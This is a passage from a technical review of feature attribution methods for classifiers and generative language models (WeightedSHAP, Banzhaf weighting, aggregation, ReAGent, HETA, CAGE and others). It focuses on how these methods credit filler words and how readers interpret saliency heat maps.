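The expectation is the model's average output over inputs that share the $k$ top-scored features. A low AUP means a few features are enough to predict the model's output.

In a simulation with a linear model and 100 correlated features, AUP was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. In tests with gradient-boosted decision trees on four regression and four classification datasets, all tabular, WeightedSHAP recovered the models' predictions with fewer features than the Shapley value did.

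The method partly guarantees that result. It picks the weights with the lowest AUP from a set that includes the Shapley weights, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure, as Kwon and Zou note. They also report how well the top features predict the true answers, which the method doesn't optimise directly. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley order never reached that score. Both orders must give the same result once every feature is present, so if the comparison ran that far, the 14 features predicted fraud better than the complete input did. That would show that the features were informative, but not that the model relied on them.

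AUP can also conflict with a model's own arithmetic. Kwon and Zou use four settings to argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly. In one of them, the model is $f = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. At the input (1, −2), the two terms are 1.5 and −2, so the output is −0.5.

| Known feature | Expected output | Error | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
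| $x_1 = 1$ | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| $x_2 = -2$ | −3.8 | 3.3 | −3.2 |

AUP treats $x_1$ as more influential than $x_2$ because its error is smaller. The Shapley value ranks $x_2$ first, as the model's own terms do, but AUP counts this ranking as a mistake.

The conditional expectation can also give credit to filler words that the model ignores. If "the" is more common in positive reviews, knowing that a review contains "the" raises the expected output even if the model ignores the word. "The" then gets credit when it is added first and none when it is added last, since the other words already determine the output. Tuning on AUP could favour either contribution, so it could reduce or increase the credit for an ignored word.

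Kwon and Zou prefer a mixture to leave-one-out partly because leave-one-out was hard to estimate. Its estimation error in their simulation was 9.23, compared with 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 6.16 for the Shapley value. This reason mostly doesn't apply to text with a fixed mask token, where a leave-one-out score needs only two runs of the model and no sampling. Their main experiments include no text. On images of handwritten digits, WeightedSHAP highlighted a stroke of a nine that SHAP missed, but Kwon and Zou had chosen images on which the two methods differed strongly.

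A weighted Banzhaf value makes a similar choice with a single number. It keeps each of the other words with probability $p$ and averages the effect of adding the scored word:

$$B_i(p) = \sum_{T \ni i} p^{\,|T|-1}\, m(T)$$

This equals the word-alone score at $p=0$, the ordinary Banzhaf value at $p=0.5$ and leave-one-out at $p=1$. In the invented model, "the" scores −0.075 at $p=0.5$ and −0.027 at $p=0.9$. A high $p$ shrinks credit that comes from fragments, but it also moves the scores of duplicated words towards zero. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) applies the weighting to interactions between pieces of an image and words of a text. Its measures include rank correlation, insertion and deletion curves, and a test of whether the scores point to the right object. None of these isolates credit on filler words.

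### Mixing several methods

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combine whole attribution methods instead of contributions within one formula. Their procedure is:

1. Run several methods on the same input, take the absolute value of every score and divide each method's scores by its largest one.
2. Draw 50 random perturbations of the input and record how the output changes.
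3. Find the weights, all at least zero and adding up to 1, that give the combined scores the lowest infidelity on those perturbations.

Step 3 has a single lowest value, which standard software finds quickly. The weights can also minimise sensitivity (how much the scores change when the input changes slightly), or both measures together.

The researchers tested the procedure on 500 ImageNet photographs with five image models, combining seven methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They measured infidelity again on 200 new perturbations:

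| Model | Best single method | Plain average | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The mixture with tuned weights beat the best single method by 7% to 13%, but the plain average never did.

The researchers tuned the weights on the measure they later reported, but the new perturbations make this a fairer test than WeightedSHAP's. The improvement also held when the type of perturbation changed. With weights tuned on blurred pixels, a ResNet18 mixture had an infidelity of 2.82 when zeros replaced the pixels, compared with 3.14 for the best single method.

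The improvement did not fully carry over to a removal test. Removing between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked pixels lowered confidence by an average of 9.50 for the mixture tuned for infidelity, compared with 9.57 for the plain average and 9.84 for VarGrad, one of the methods in the mixture. The mixture tuned for low sensitivity did best, at 10.37, although it was tuned without checking whether the scores matched changes in the output.

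### Errors that survive the mixing

Decker and colleagues prove how much a mixture can gain. Let $Q$ be an error measure such as infidelity, let $\phi^k$ be the scores from method $k$ and $\omega_k$ its weight, and let $\phi^\omega$ be the mixture:

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_k \omega_k\, Q(\phi^k) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \omega_k \big\|\gamma\,(\phi^k - \phi^\omega)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ represents the perturbations. The first term is the weighted average of the methods' errors, and the second, which is subtracted, measures how much the methods disagree about the effect of each perturbation. If every method makes the same mistake, the second term is zero and the combined explanation makes that mistake too. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining diverse methods.

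A word's score in the mixture always lies between the lowest and highest scores the methods gave it. If each of seven methods gives "the" a score of at least 0.2, so does every mixture of them, even if the word is unimportant. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, the gradient methods and SHAP agreed fairly closely but predicted the measured effects poorly, so this kind of shared error is a realistic concern.

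A filler word can even move up the ranking when the methods disagree about everything else. Suppose two methods score three words of the film phrase, scaled so that each method's highest score is 1:

| | gorgeous | witty | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Method 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Neither method ranks "a" first, but their average does. An older rule that Decker and colleagues use for comparison would make this worse by dividing each word's average score by how much the methods disagree about that word. The methods agree perfectly on "a", so the rule divides its score by a number close to zero and puts it far ahead.

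Taking absolute values before averaging scores prevents errors with opposite signs from canceling. If one method gives "the" +0.2 and another gives it −0.2, their average is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.2. Scores on words that a model ignores may well have inconsistent signs, so keeping the signs would be worthwhile for text.

Infidelity is still a better tuning target for this purpose than comprehensiveness because it uses the sizes of the scores, but minimising it doesn't guarantee less credit for filler words. For "a truly wonderful film", explanation A gave "a" a score of zero and explanation B gave it 0.07. If we mix the raw scores and measure the error by removing one word at a time, the best mixture is about 95% A and 5% B. It lowers the average squared error from 0.00015 to 0.00012 because B's low score for "wonderful" corrects A's slightly high one. But it also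 raises the score for "a" very slightly, from zero to about 0.004, although the model ignores the word.

Adding more methods soon made little difference. With ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven. In another test, infidelity was 2.82 with three gradient methods, 2.92 with three methods that remove parts of the image, and 2.76 with all six. The best weights also varied widely from one image to the next, so an analyst can't tune them once and reuse them.

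### Reweighting inside the network

Averaging attention weights over all heads treats every head as equally informative. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduce AT2, a method that uses the attention weights of different heads as features. It learns how much weight to give each head from ablations, experiments that remove earlier tokens and measure the effect. It performed about as well as methods that need many ablations for each explanation, with much less computation. Using AT2 to remove less important parts of the context in a question-answering task also improved the answers.

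This could reduce the credit given to filler words if some heads attend to articles and commas without affecting the output, since those heads would get little weight. But AT2 learns to match the effects of ablations, so if deleting a comma changes the output because it damages the text, the learned weights can reproduce that effect.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the gradient calculation itself. Its method, GIM, modifies the backward pass to account for interactions and then computes

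$$\phi_i = (e_i - \tilde{e}) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $\tilde{e}$ is the embedding of a whitespace token and $z$ is the output. This is gradient times input with a whitespace baseline in place of zero. If the embedding of "the" happens to lie close to that of whitespace, "the" will tend to get a low score whether or not the model relies on it, so a cleaner heat map could come from the baseline rather than the modified gradients.

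### When the replacement word has an opinion

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) starts with the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT model labelled negative. Lu asked NLP researchers for plausible rankings of the words and kept the one that did best on faithfulness tests: "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". "Fun" comes last because it counts against the negative label.

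Shapley values estimated with randomly sampled replacement words picked out "confusing" and "fun" as the two most influential words, but they usually misplaced "plot" and "but". Replacements that fit the surrounding words had the same problem. Two of Lu's comparisons show why, with "is fun but" kept and the last word already replaced:

| Text with "plot" | Probability of negative | Text with a replacement | Probability of negative | Contribution of "plot" |
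|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot is fun but brief | 0.035 | practice is fun but brief | 0.515 | −0.480 |
| plot is fun but vague | 0.711 | script is fun but vague | 0.820 | −0.109 |

"Plot" gets negative credit here because the score compares it with "practice" and "script", which push the model further towards a negative label.

The ideal replacement, Lu argues, would reveal nothing about the label. Searching for such words would be slow, so the method keeps the sampled replacements and gives less weight to informative ones. The weight is the normalised entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's labels given the replacement $x'_i$:

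$$\hat{H}(x'_i) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid x'_i)\,\log_2 p(y_j \mid x'_i)$$

$L$ is the number of labels. With two labels, a replacement that leaves the model at 50–50 gets a weight of 1, and one that puts it at 90–10 gets 0.47. Each sampled contribution to the Shapley value then becomes

$$f(\text{text with word } i) - \hat{H}(x'_i)\, f(\text{text with } x'_i)$$

If "practice" had a weight of 0.47, the contribution of "plot" in the first comparison would be −0.21 instead of −0.48. This weighting combines interaction-free and interaction-aware information, since the entropy depends only on the replacement word and the Shapley value depends on the scored word in context. But the interaction-free part describes the replacement, not the word being scored.

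The formula can give positive credit to filler words that the model ignores. Suppose replacing "is" leaves the probability at 0.80 and the replacement has a weight of 0.9. The contribution should be zero, but the formula gives 0.80 − (0.9 × 0.80) = 0.08. This happens whenever the replacement is informative, because Lu's published algorithm doesn't rescale the weights to average 1. Dividing by the average weight would remove most of this bias.

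If the replacements are random, the extra credit should be similar for every word and hardly affect the ranking. If they are chosen to fit the context, the extra credit may depend on the position. Likely replacements for "confusing" include words such as "boring", which get low weights and therefore add more credit. Likely replacements for "the" include "a" and "this", which would add little if the model is unsure about them on their own. The method could then favour content words partly because of the words that usually replace them.

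Lu tested the method with BERT and RoBERTa on five text datasets covering film and business reviews, sentence pairs, voice commands and newsgroup posts. The entropy weights avoid the circularity in WeightedSHAP because they have no setting to tune on the test results. With BERT, reweighting improved both kinds of Shapley value on all the removal tests, and reweighted random replacements did best overall.

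Those tests were comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a log-odds version of removal. They support Lu's claim that the ranking of the words improved, but they can't detect extra credit spread over every word. That extra credit might even improve the result of a soft-masking test, since Huang and Chan found that higher average scores can do so.

Lu also compared the rankings with those of one NLP researcher, on 83 film reviews and 86 voice commands for BERT:

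| Replacement words | Reviews: ordinary | Reviews: reweighted | Commands: ordinary | Commands: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.097 | 0.229 | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| Chosen to fit the context | 0.115 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.095 |

The correlations are all low, and reweighting raised them clearly only on the reviews. The human rankings did no better than the Shapley methods on faithfulness tests, so closer agreement with the human rankings would be evidence only of plausibility. Lu didn't report how much credit articles or punctuation received before and after reweighting.

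### Less credit for connectives

*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents EmSHAP, a method that does come with a claim about filler words. EmSHAP keeps the ordinary Shapley weights but tries to model missing features more accurately. It combines an energy-based model, a network that learns which combinations of values are likely without having to compute exact probabilities, with a recurrent network that proposes values for the missing features. During training, it hides a growing share of the features, from 20% to 80%.

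The researchers applied it to a convolutional network that sorts questions with 87.7% accuracy into six types, such as people, places or numbers. They added words in order of importance and measured the area under the output curve, then did the same while removing words. A good ranking gives a large area when adding words and a small one when removing them.

| Method | Adding words | Removing words |
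|---|---|---|
| EmSHAP | 0.948 | 0.103 |
| SamplingSHAP | 0.888 | 0.155 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.875 | 0.135 |
| SVARM | 0.846 | 0.187 |
| FastSHAP | 0.815 | 0.194 |
| VAEAC | 0.725 | 0.316 |

EmSHAP ranked the words best on both tests. VAEAC also generates missing values from the remaining ones but came last, so generating replacements isn't enough by itself. A basic energy-based model without the recurrent network or the growing share of hidden words scored 0.808 and 0.213, also worse than KernelSHAP.

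Lu, Zeng and colleagues list among EmSHAP's main advantages that it gives less credit to question marks, "What" and connectives. Their evidence is six example questions, one of each type, in which EmSHAP gave less credit to words such as "the", "in" and "are". They don't report an average over the test set.

They defend the lower scores by arguing that such words depend heavily on context and that people pay little attention to them when interpreting a question. That is an argument about plausibility, and if the words depend on context, we should expect them to interact with other words, which Shapley values are supposed to take into account. "What" could also matter to the network even though it starts many kinds of question, because it makes questions about people, places and dates less likely.

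Connectives might also score low because of the flaw Pham and colleagues found in input marginalisation, since a good generator often puts back an easily guessed "in the". Replacing "in the" with other words in the six questions would show whether the network's output depends on it.

The most direct way to suppress filler words is to penalise them for being common. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) does this while looking for the words that make language models respond defensively. It divides each integrated-gradients score by the word's frequency in English:

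$$\text{AdjIG}_i = \frac{\text{IG}_i}{\text{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}$$

The experiments use $\beta = 1$. The stated aim is to bring out content words, which makes sense for listing likely triggers, but the penalty fails as a correction for over-attribution because it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of English words, "not" 0.5% and "bad" 0.02%. For the Shapley values in the invented example, the formula then gives −1 to "the", 120 to "not" and −750 to "bad". "The" almost disappears, but "bad" now outweighs "not" by six to one, and the scores indicate a negative review when the model's output is positive. In the beer reviews where only the articles revealed the label, the same penalty would lower the articles' scores relative to those of other words.

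## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

A classifier reads a text and returns one answer. A generative model such as Llama writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, y_3, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer, so each factor depends on everything the model has written so far. An answer of 100 tokens therefore has 100 outputs to explain, each with its own set of scores, and most sets include scores for words the model wrote itself. The input also contains tokens the user never typed, such as the markers that open and close each turn of a chat.

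### Five choices behind one score

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". Both explanations can be correct. The French words help to predict "noir", which is masculine to agree with "chien", but they don't explain why the model chose the word for black rather than another colour.

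Nguyen argues that a score has no definite meaning until the analyst has fixed five things:

| What to fix | Options for "noir" |
|---|---|
| The score to explain | Its logit, probability or log-probability |
| What stays constant | Nothing, or the French words already written |
| The output | "noir" alone, or the whole French sentence |
| The generation process | Writing from left to right, or filling in masked text over several rounds |
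| The tokens that can receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the earlier French words |

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open-weight model, gave to 120 factual questions. The question received 25% of the total absolute credit, the words the model had already written received 29%, and the system prompt (general instructions placed before the question) received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat's formatting tokens.

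Concluding from the 29% that the model relied on its own words more than on the question would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains a false claim, and most of the credit for that claim goes to the preceding words of the summary. The source document could still be responsible, because it shaped those words. To find out which part of the document contributed directly, the analyst has to hold the preceding words constant and score only the document.

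Holding them constant also changes the scores of the other tokens. When Nguyen did this, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared only about half of their top five tokens. Explaining the log-probability instead of the probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. The rankings differ because integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path. At each point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ by a factor of $p$, and $p$ changes along the path, so the two totals weight the points differently. Plain gradient scores, which use a single point, would rank the tokens identically.

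Integrated-gradients scores should add up to the change in output, but for OLMoE they also fail to do so. The model sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the choice of experts can switch along the path from baseline to input, causing jumps in the output that gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the original choice of experts reduced the gap to 17%. The rankings still beat random ones on 91% of the outputs in a deletion test, so a ranking can be useful even when the scores don't add up.

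### Why the first token gets so much attention

Nguyen attributes much of the 36% on formatting to the start token, a fixed marker placed before every text, and describes it as an attention sink. An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention regardless of its meaning. The usual explanation is that each head's weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head, and the first token can always receive that weight because every later position can attend to it.

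This makes attention-based scores misleading because a token with a large weight can contribute very little information. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the start token, whose transformed vector has a length of 0.1, and a weight of 0.05 on "black", whose transformed vector has a length of 4. The start token adds a vector of length 0.08 to the result, and "black" adds one of length 0.2. A heat map of the weights would shade the start token 16 times as dark as "black".

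The sink still affects the calculation. Removing it would spread its weight over the other tokens and could change the output considerably. This may be why it also scores high under integrated gradients, which compares the real input with all-zero embeddings. That comparison measures the effect of introducing the start token, so the sink's high score may be correct but useless to someone who wants to know which words of the prompt mattered.

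Attention sinks could also raise the attention scores of filler words. If the software adds no start token, the first token is often an ordinary word such as "The". A high attention score on that word could then come from its position.

### Leaving out the formatting tokens

An analyst can drop the formatting tokens after scoring or exclude them beforehand. Dropping them afterwards only rescales the remaining scores. In Nguyen's experiment, the question's share would rise from 25% to 39%, but the ranking of its words would stay the same. To exclude them beforehand, the analyst keeps the formatting tokens at their real values while the method varies everything else, which can change the ranking. This is usually better for questions about the prompt, because the model never runs on a broken chat format. It would hide a model's sensitivity to the format itself, so an analyst who suspects that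 should test it separately.

The case for excluding stop words is much weaker than the case for excluding formatting tokens. Formatting tokens are the same in every prompt, so they can't by themselves explain why two prompts get different answers, whereas stop words vary and the model may use them. Many stop-word lists include "not", which turned criticism into praise in the invented sentiment model. In the beer reviews with planted articles, excluding stop words would remove the only evidence the model had.

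### ReAGent: replacing words in random groups

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, proposed one of the first attribution methods designed for generative models. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works without access to the network's weights. To explain one generated token, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give every earlier token a random starting score.
2. Choose 30% of these tokens at random and replace them with words suggested by RoBERTa.
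3. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the generated token. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the score of each replaced token and subtract the same amount from all the others.
4. Repeat until the model still ranks the generated token among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.
5. Convert the totals into positive scores that add up to one, and average the results of three runs.

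If replacing a group that contains "Japan" and "the" lowers the probability of "Tokyo" by 0.4, both words gain 0.85. Only further rounds that replace one word without the other can separate them. Since the procedure stops as soon as the test in step 4 succeeds, a filler word may keep credit that it gained by chance. "The" can also get too little credit, because it is easy to guess and RoBERTa will often put it back. Pham and colleagues found the same flaw in input marginalisation.

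Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven older methods on six models from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The models had to predict a related word such as "Tokyo", answer questions about short stories and continue biographies, with one dataset for each task. Zhao and Shan adapted the soft-masking tests to generation and reported each result as the logarithm of its ratio to a random baseline. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its lead in soft comprehensiveness was large on the related-word task (5.40, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients) and tiny on biographies (1.98, compared with 1.91 for LIME). These tests don't control how much of the text each method keeps, and Huang and Chan later showed that this can distort such comparisons.

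In Zhao and Shan's related-word task, each text contained a distracting sentence that didn't change the model's prediction. For the smaller GPT-2 model, they checked whether each method's top words included the key word, such as "Japan", and whether any came from the distracting sentence. This is similar to measuring credit on filler words, which they didn't do.

| Method | Included the key word | Avoided the distractor |
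|---|---|---|
| Attention combined across layers | 35.7% | 93.0% |
| Last-layer attention | 89.8% | 74.5% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| Average attention | 93.6% | 70.7% |
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 100% | 66.7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% |
| Gradient times input | 47.1% | 47.1% |

The method that best avoided the distractor missed the key word in almost two thirds of the texts. ReAGent did well on both measures but hardly differed from average attention, despite its large lead on the soft-masking tests. A text fails the second test if even one distractor word is selected, whether it is "grandmother" or "a", so the results don't show which kind of word caused the failures.

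### HETA: adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements into one score for token $i$:

$$\phi_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The first factor, $M_i$, follows attention through the layers from token $i$ to the position of the generated token. It multiplies the attention by the size of the vector that each token passes on, which should reduce the credit given to attention sinks. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes when the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ measures how far masking the token shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

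$$I_i = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P_{\setminus i}(v)}$$

The experiments give $S_i$ and $I_i$ equal weights of 0.5. Because $I_i$ covers the whole vocabulary, a comma could get credit for shifting probability between two words that the model didn't choose. $I_i$ also has the usual problem of masking, because it counts the model's reaction to damaged text as the token's influence.

HETA's curvature term should help where the gradient is close to zero, but it doesn't help in the paper's own example, a ReLU unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the curvature is zero too. The paper also describes the term as capturing interactions between tokens, but the published algorithm only uses second derivatives within each token's own embedding. For the function $x_1 x_2$, only the mixed second derivative is nonzero, so the algorithm would give both inputs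 a curvature score of zero. In practice, HETA picks up interactions mainly through masking.

One test measured over-attribution. For each output, the researchers took the ten highest-scored tokens, altered each token's contribution inside the network and measured the drop in the output's log-probability. They counted a token as misattributed if the log-probability fell by less than 0.01. The table shows the share of misattributed tokens over 2,000 examples.

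| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 12% | 14% |
| Ranking by interventions alone | 21% | 23% |
| HETA without $M_i$ | 27% | 28% |
| Attention combined across layers | 30% | 31% |
| Gradient | 35% | 36% |

If these figures hold up, around a third of the tokens that gradients rank highest have almost no effect on their own. Pramanik and colleagues don't report how many of them were filler words. Some of these tokens could carry information that also appears elsewhere in the text, so that altering one copy changes little.

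The paper's main comparison covers four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and uses the same three datasets as ReAGent. With GPT-J on the related-word task, HETA's soft comprehensiveness is 10.3, and the next best method's is 2.05. But five of the nine rows for competing methods can't be independent measurements of those methods on GPT-J, because they match, to within rounding, rows in Zhao and Shan's table of averages over six models. Four of the five appear under a different method's name. For example, all six figures for ContextCite match those for gradient times input in the older paper.

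A second problem affects a test on 2,000 texts that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer. The score is the share of credit on the relevant words minus the share on the story, so it can't exceed 1, but the paper reports scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. On an ordinary deletion test with GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60 and the next best method scored 0.59. That small lead is more believable than the fivefold lead, and the misattribution rates need replication before anyone relies on them.

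### CAGE: following credit through the answer

Holding the written words constant, as Nguyen did, leaves out the prompt's indirect influence through those words. If a model solves a problem in steps, a number in the prompt may affect only the first step, and the first step may then determine the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present CAGE, a method that adds this indirect influence. It works with any attribution method:

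1. Score each generated sentence against all the earlier text, including the sentences the model has already written.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each sentence's scores by their total so that they add up to one.
3. Pass the credit that went to generated sentences back to the text that those sentences depended on, until all of it reaches the prompt.

Suppose the prompt has two sentences and the model writes one step of reasoning and an answer. The reasoning step gets 90% of its credit from the first prompt sentence and 10% from the second. The answer gets 10% from the first, 30% from the second and 60% from the reasoning step. Looking only at direct influence, the second prompt sentence seems three times as important as the first. CAGE gives the first sentence 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64 and the second 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36. If the matrix $A$ contains all the direct scores,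 the same calculation for every sentence at once is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Step 2 can create false credit. If a model writes "Let's work through this" whatever the prompt contains, that sentence's scores will all be close to zero. Dividing by their total turns this noise into a full unit of credit, which step 3 can pass on to unimportant parts of the prompt. Setting negative scores to zero also hides text that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices because, without them, the credit grew out of control or cancelled out.

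They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and checked how many of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain was for ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458. In deletion tests on these problems and two other datasets, CAGE beat versions of the same methods that ignore indirect influence in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

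The coverage test can miss misplaced credit. If the relevant sentences each received exactly half of an equal share of the credit, coverage would be perfect even though the other half went to irrelevant sentences. The experiments score whole sentences, so they give no information about articles or commas. SPEX looks for interactions within the input, so it doesn't solve the problem CAGE addresses, which is influence that passes through the output.

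### Training a model to be explained

All of these methods try to explain a model whose training took no account of explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an alternative from the company Guide Labs, where Nguyen also works. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. The training aims to satisfy two conditions for a faithful attribution:

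- **Agreement.** The scores correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the output's logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change the scores predict, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$ for some small tolerance $\xi$.
- **Validity.** The intervention produces an input or internal state of a kind that the model met in training.

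A word's score is the drop in the logit when a mask token replaces it. Validity holds because the model saw masked texts throughout its training. Agreement holds for single words because the score is the measured drop, but it can still fail for groups of words, as it did with the "either feature" model.

Masked training doesn't guarantee correct scores for filler words either. A model that has learned to fill in masks may infer a missing "the" from the neighbouring words and process the text as if it were there. The word would then score close to zero even if the model relies on it. This is the same problem as with predictable replacements, except that here the model supplies the replacement.

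Steerling-8B also has a layer that splits each output logit into contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder that no concept explains. This split is exact by design, so it meets the agreement condition without needing a tolerance. But it attributes the logit to topics such as "sports" rather than to words in the prompt. A label may also describe only part of what its concept represents.

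Guide Labs trained the model on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark performance was within roughly 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. It reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Preparing the data may be the greater burden, since the company had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens with them. The approach also requires control over training, so it can't explain a model already in use.

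## What do highlighted filler words do to the people who read them?

People who read a heat map also have their own ideas about which words matter. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, measured how much those ideas affect how readers interpret the shading. They showed people sentences with shaded words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. In the first two studies the shading was random, so any other consistent pattern in the ratings came from the readers or the display.

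| | English reviews | German fact-checking | English reviews, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Ratings | 7,500 | 3,750 | 9,000 |
| Source of the shading | Random | Random | Integrated gradients |
| What shifted ratings besides colour | Word length, sentence length, order of sentences, sentiment, rank within the sentence | Word length, sentence length, order of sentences, position, capitalisation, grammatical role | Word length, word frequency, rank within the sentence |

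Colour had by far the largest effect in the first study. But at the same shade, readers gave longer words higher ratings, up to about eight letters. This may be because the colour fills the whole word, so the box on "seductive" is nine times as wide as the box on "a". They also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones. Filler words are short and neutral, so readers will tend to rate a dark "a" below an equally dark "seductive".

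Capitalisation mattered only in the German study, where words entirely in capitals got the highest ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) also found an effect of capitalisation in a later experiment on English Wikipedia sentences, so "The" at the start of a sentence might seem slightly more important than "the" in the middle.

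One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Schuff and colleagues see comments like this as a sign that people rate how important a word seems to them, not how important it is to the model. However, the question was about importance to the model, and someone who suspects that the explanation is wrong has good reason to discount a red full stop. The study can't show whether participants misread the heat map or reasonably doubted it. Either way, readers may discount a filler word that the model does use.

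### The effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the shading of one word changes how people rate the next. They asked 100 people to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, with shading that supposedly came from a fact-checking model. The shading was random for 64 of the people and came from SHAP for the other 36.

When words were shaded at random, readers rated a moderately shaded word closer to the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a darker one made the word seem less important. The researchers counted two words as a phrase only if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. Articles go with so many nouns that most pairs such as "the movie" probably fail the second condition. A dark "the" could then make "movie" seem less important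 than its own shade indicates.

With SHAP scores, the clearest effects came from the word to the right in the same phrase, so it isn't settled whether the left or right neighbor matters more. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist, but don't claim that it measures how large they are in other settings.

### Bars and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues compared ordinary shading with two other displays. The first put a bar of fixed width beside each word, and the bar's height showed the score. This removed the effect of word length, since "a" got as much space as "seductive". Bars therefore suit an auditor looking for suspicious filler words.

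The second display corrected the colours. A statistical model fitted to the first study predicted which words readers would overrate or underrate, and the software lightened or darkened those words to compensate. This stopped ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other effects persisted in both displays. Corrected colours also no longer show the score that the attribution method calculated, so they are a poor choice for checking the method.

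### Hiding the filler words

A common, simpler fix is to leave stop words out of the display. This makes a heat map more plausible by removing words readers would question, but it doesn't make any score more accurate.

Explanation B of "a truly wonderful film" gave credit to "a" although the model ignored it. If "a" is hidden, the reader sees almost equal scores for the other three words, even though "wonderful" has by far the largest effect on the output. Those scores are still badly wrong, and hiding "a" removes the only visible sign of the error.

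Hiding stop words does more harm when the model relies on them. In Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews with planted articles, hiding them would leave a heat map of only words that couldn't have revealed the label.

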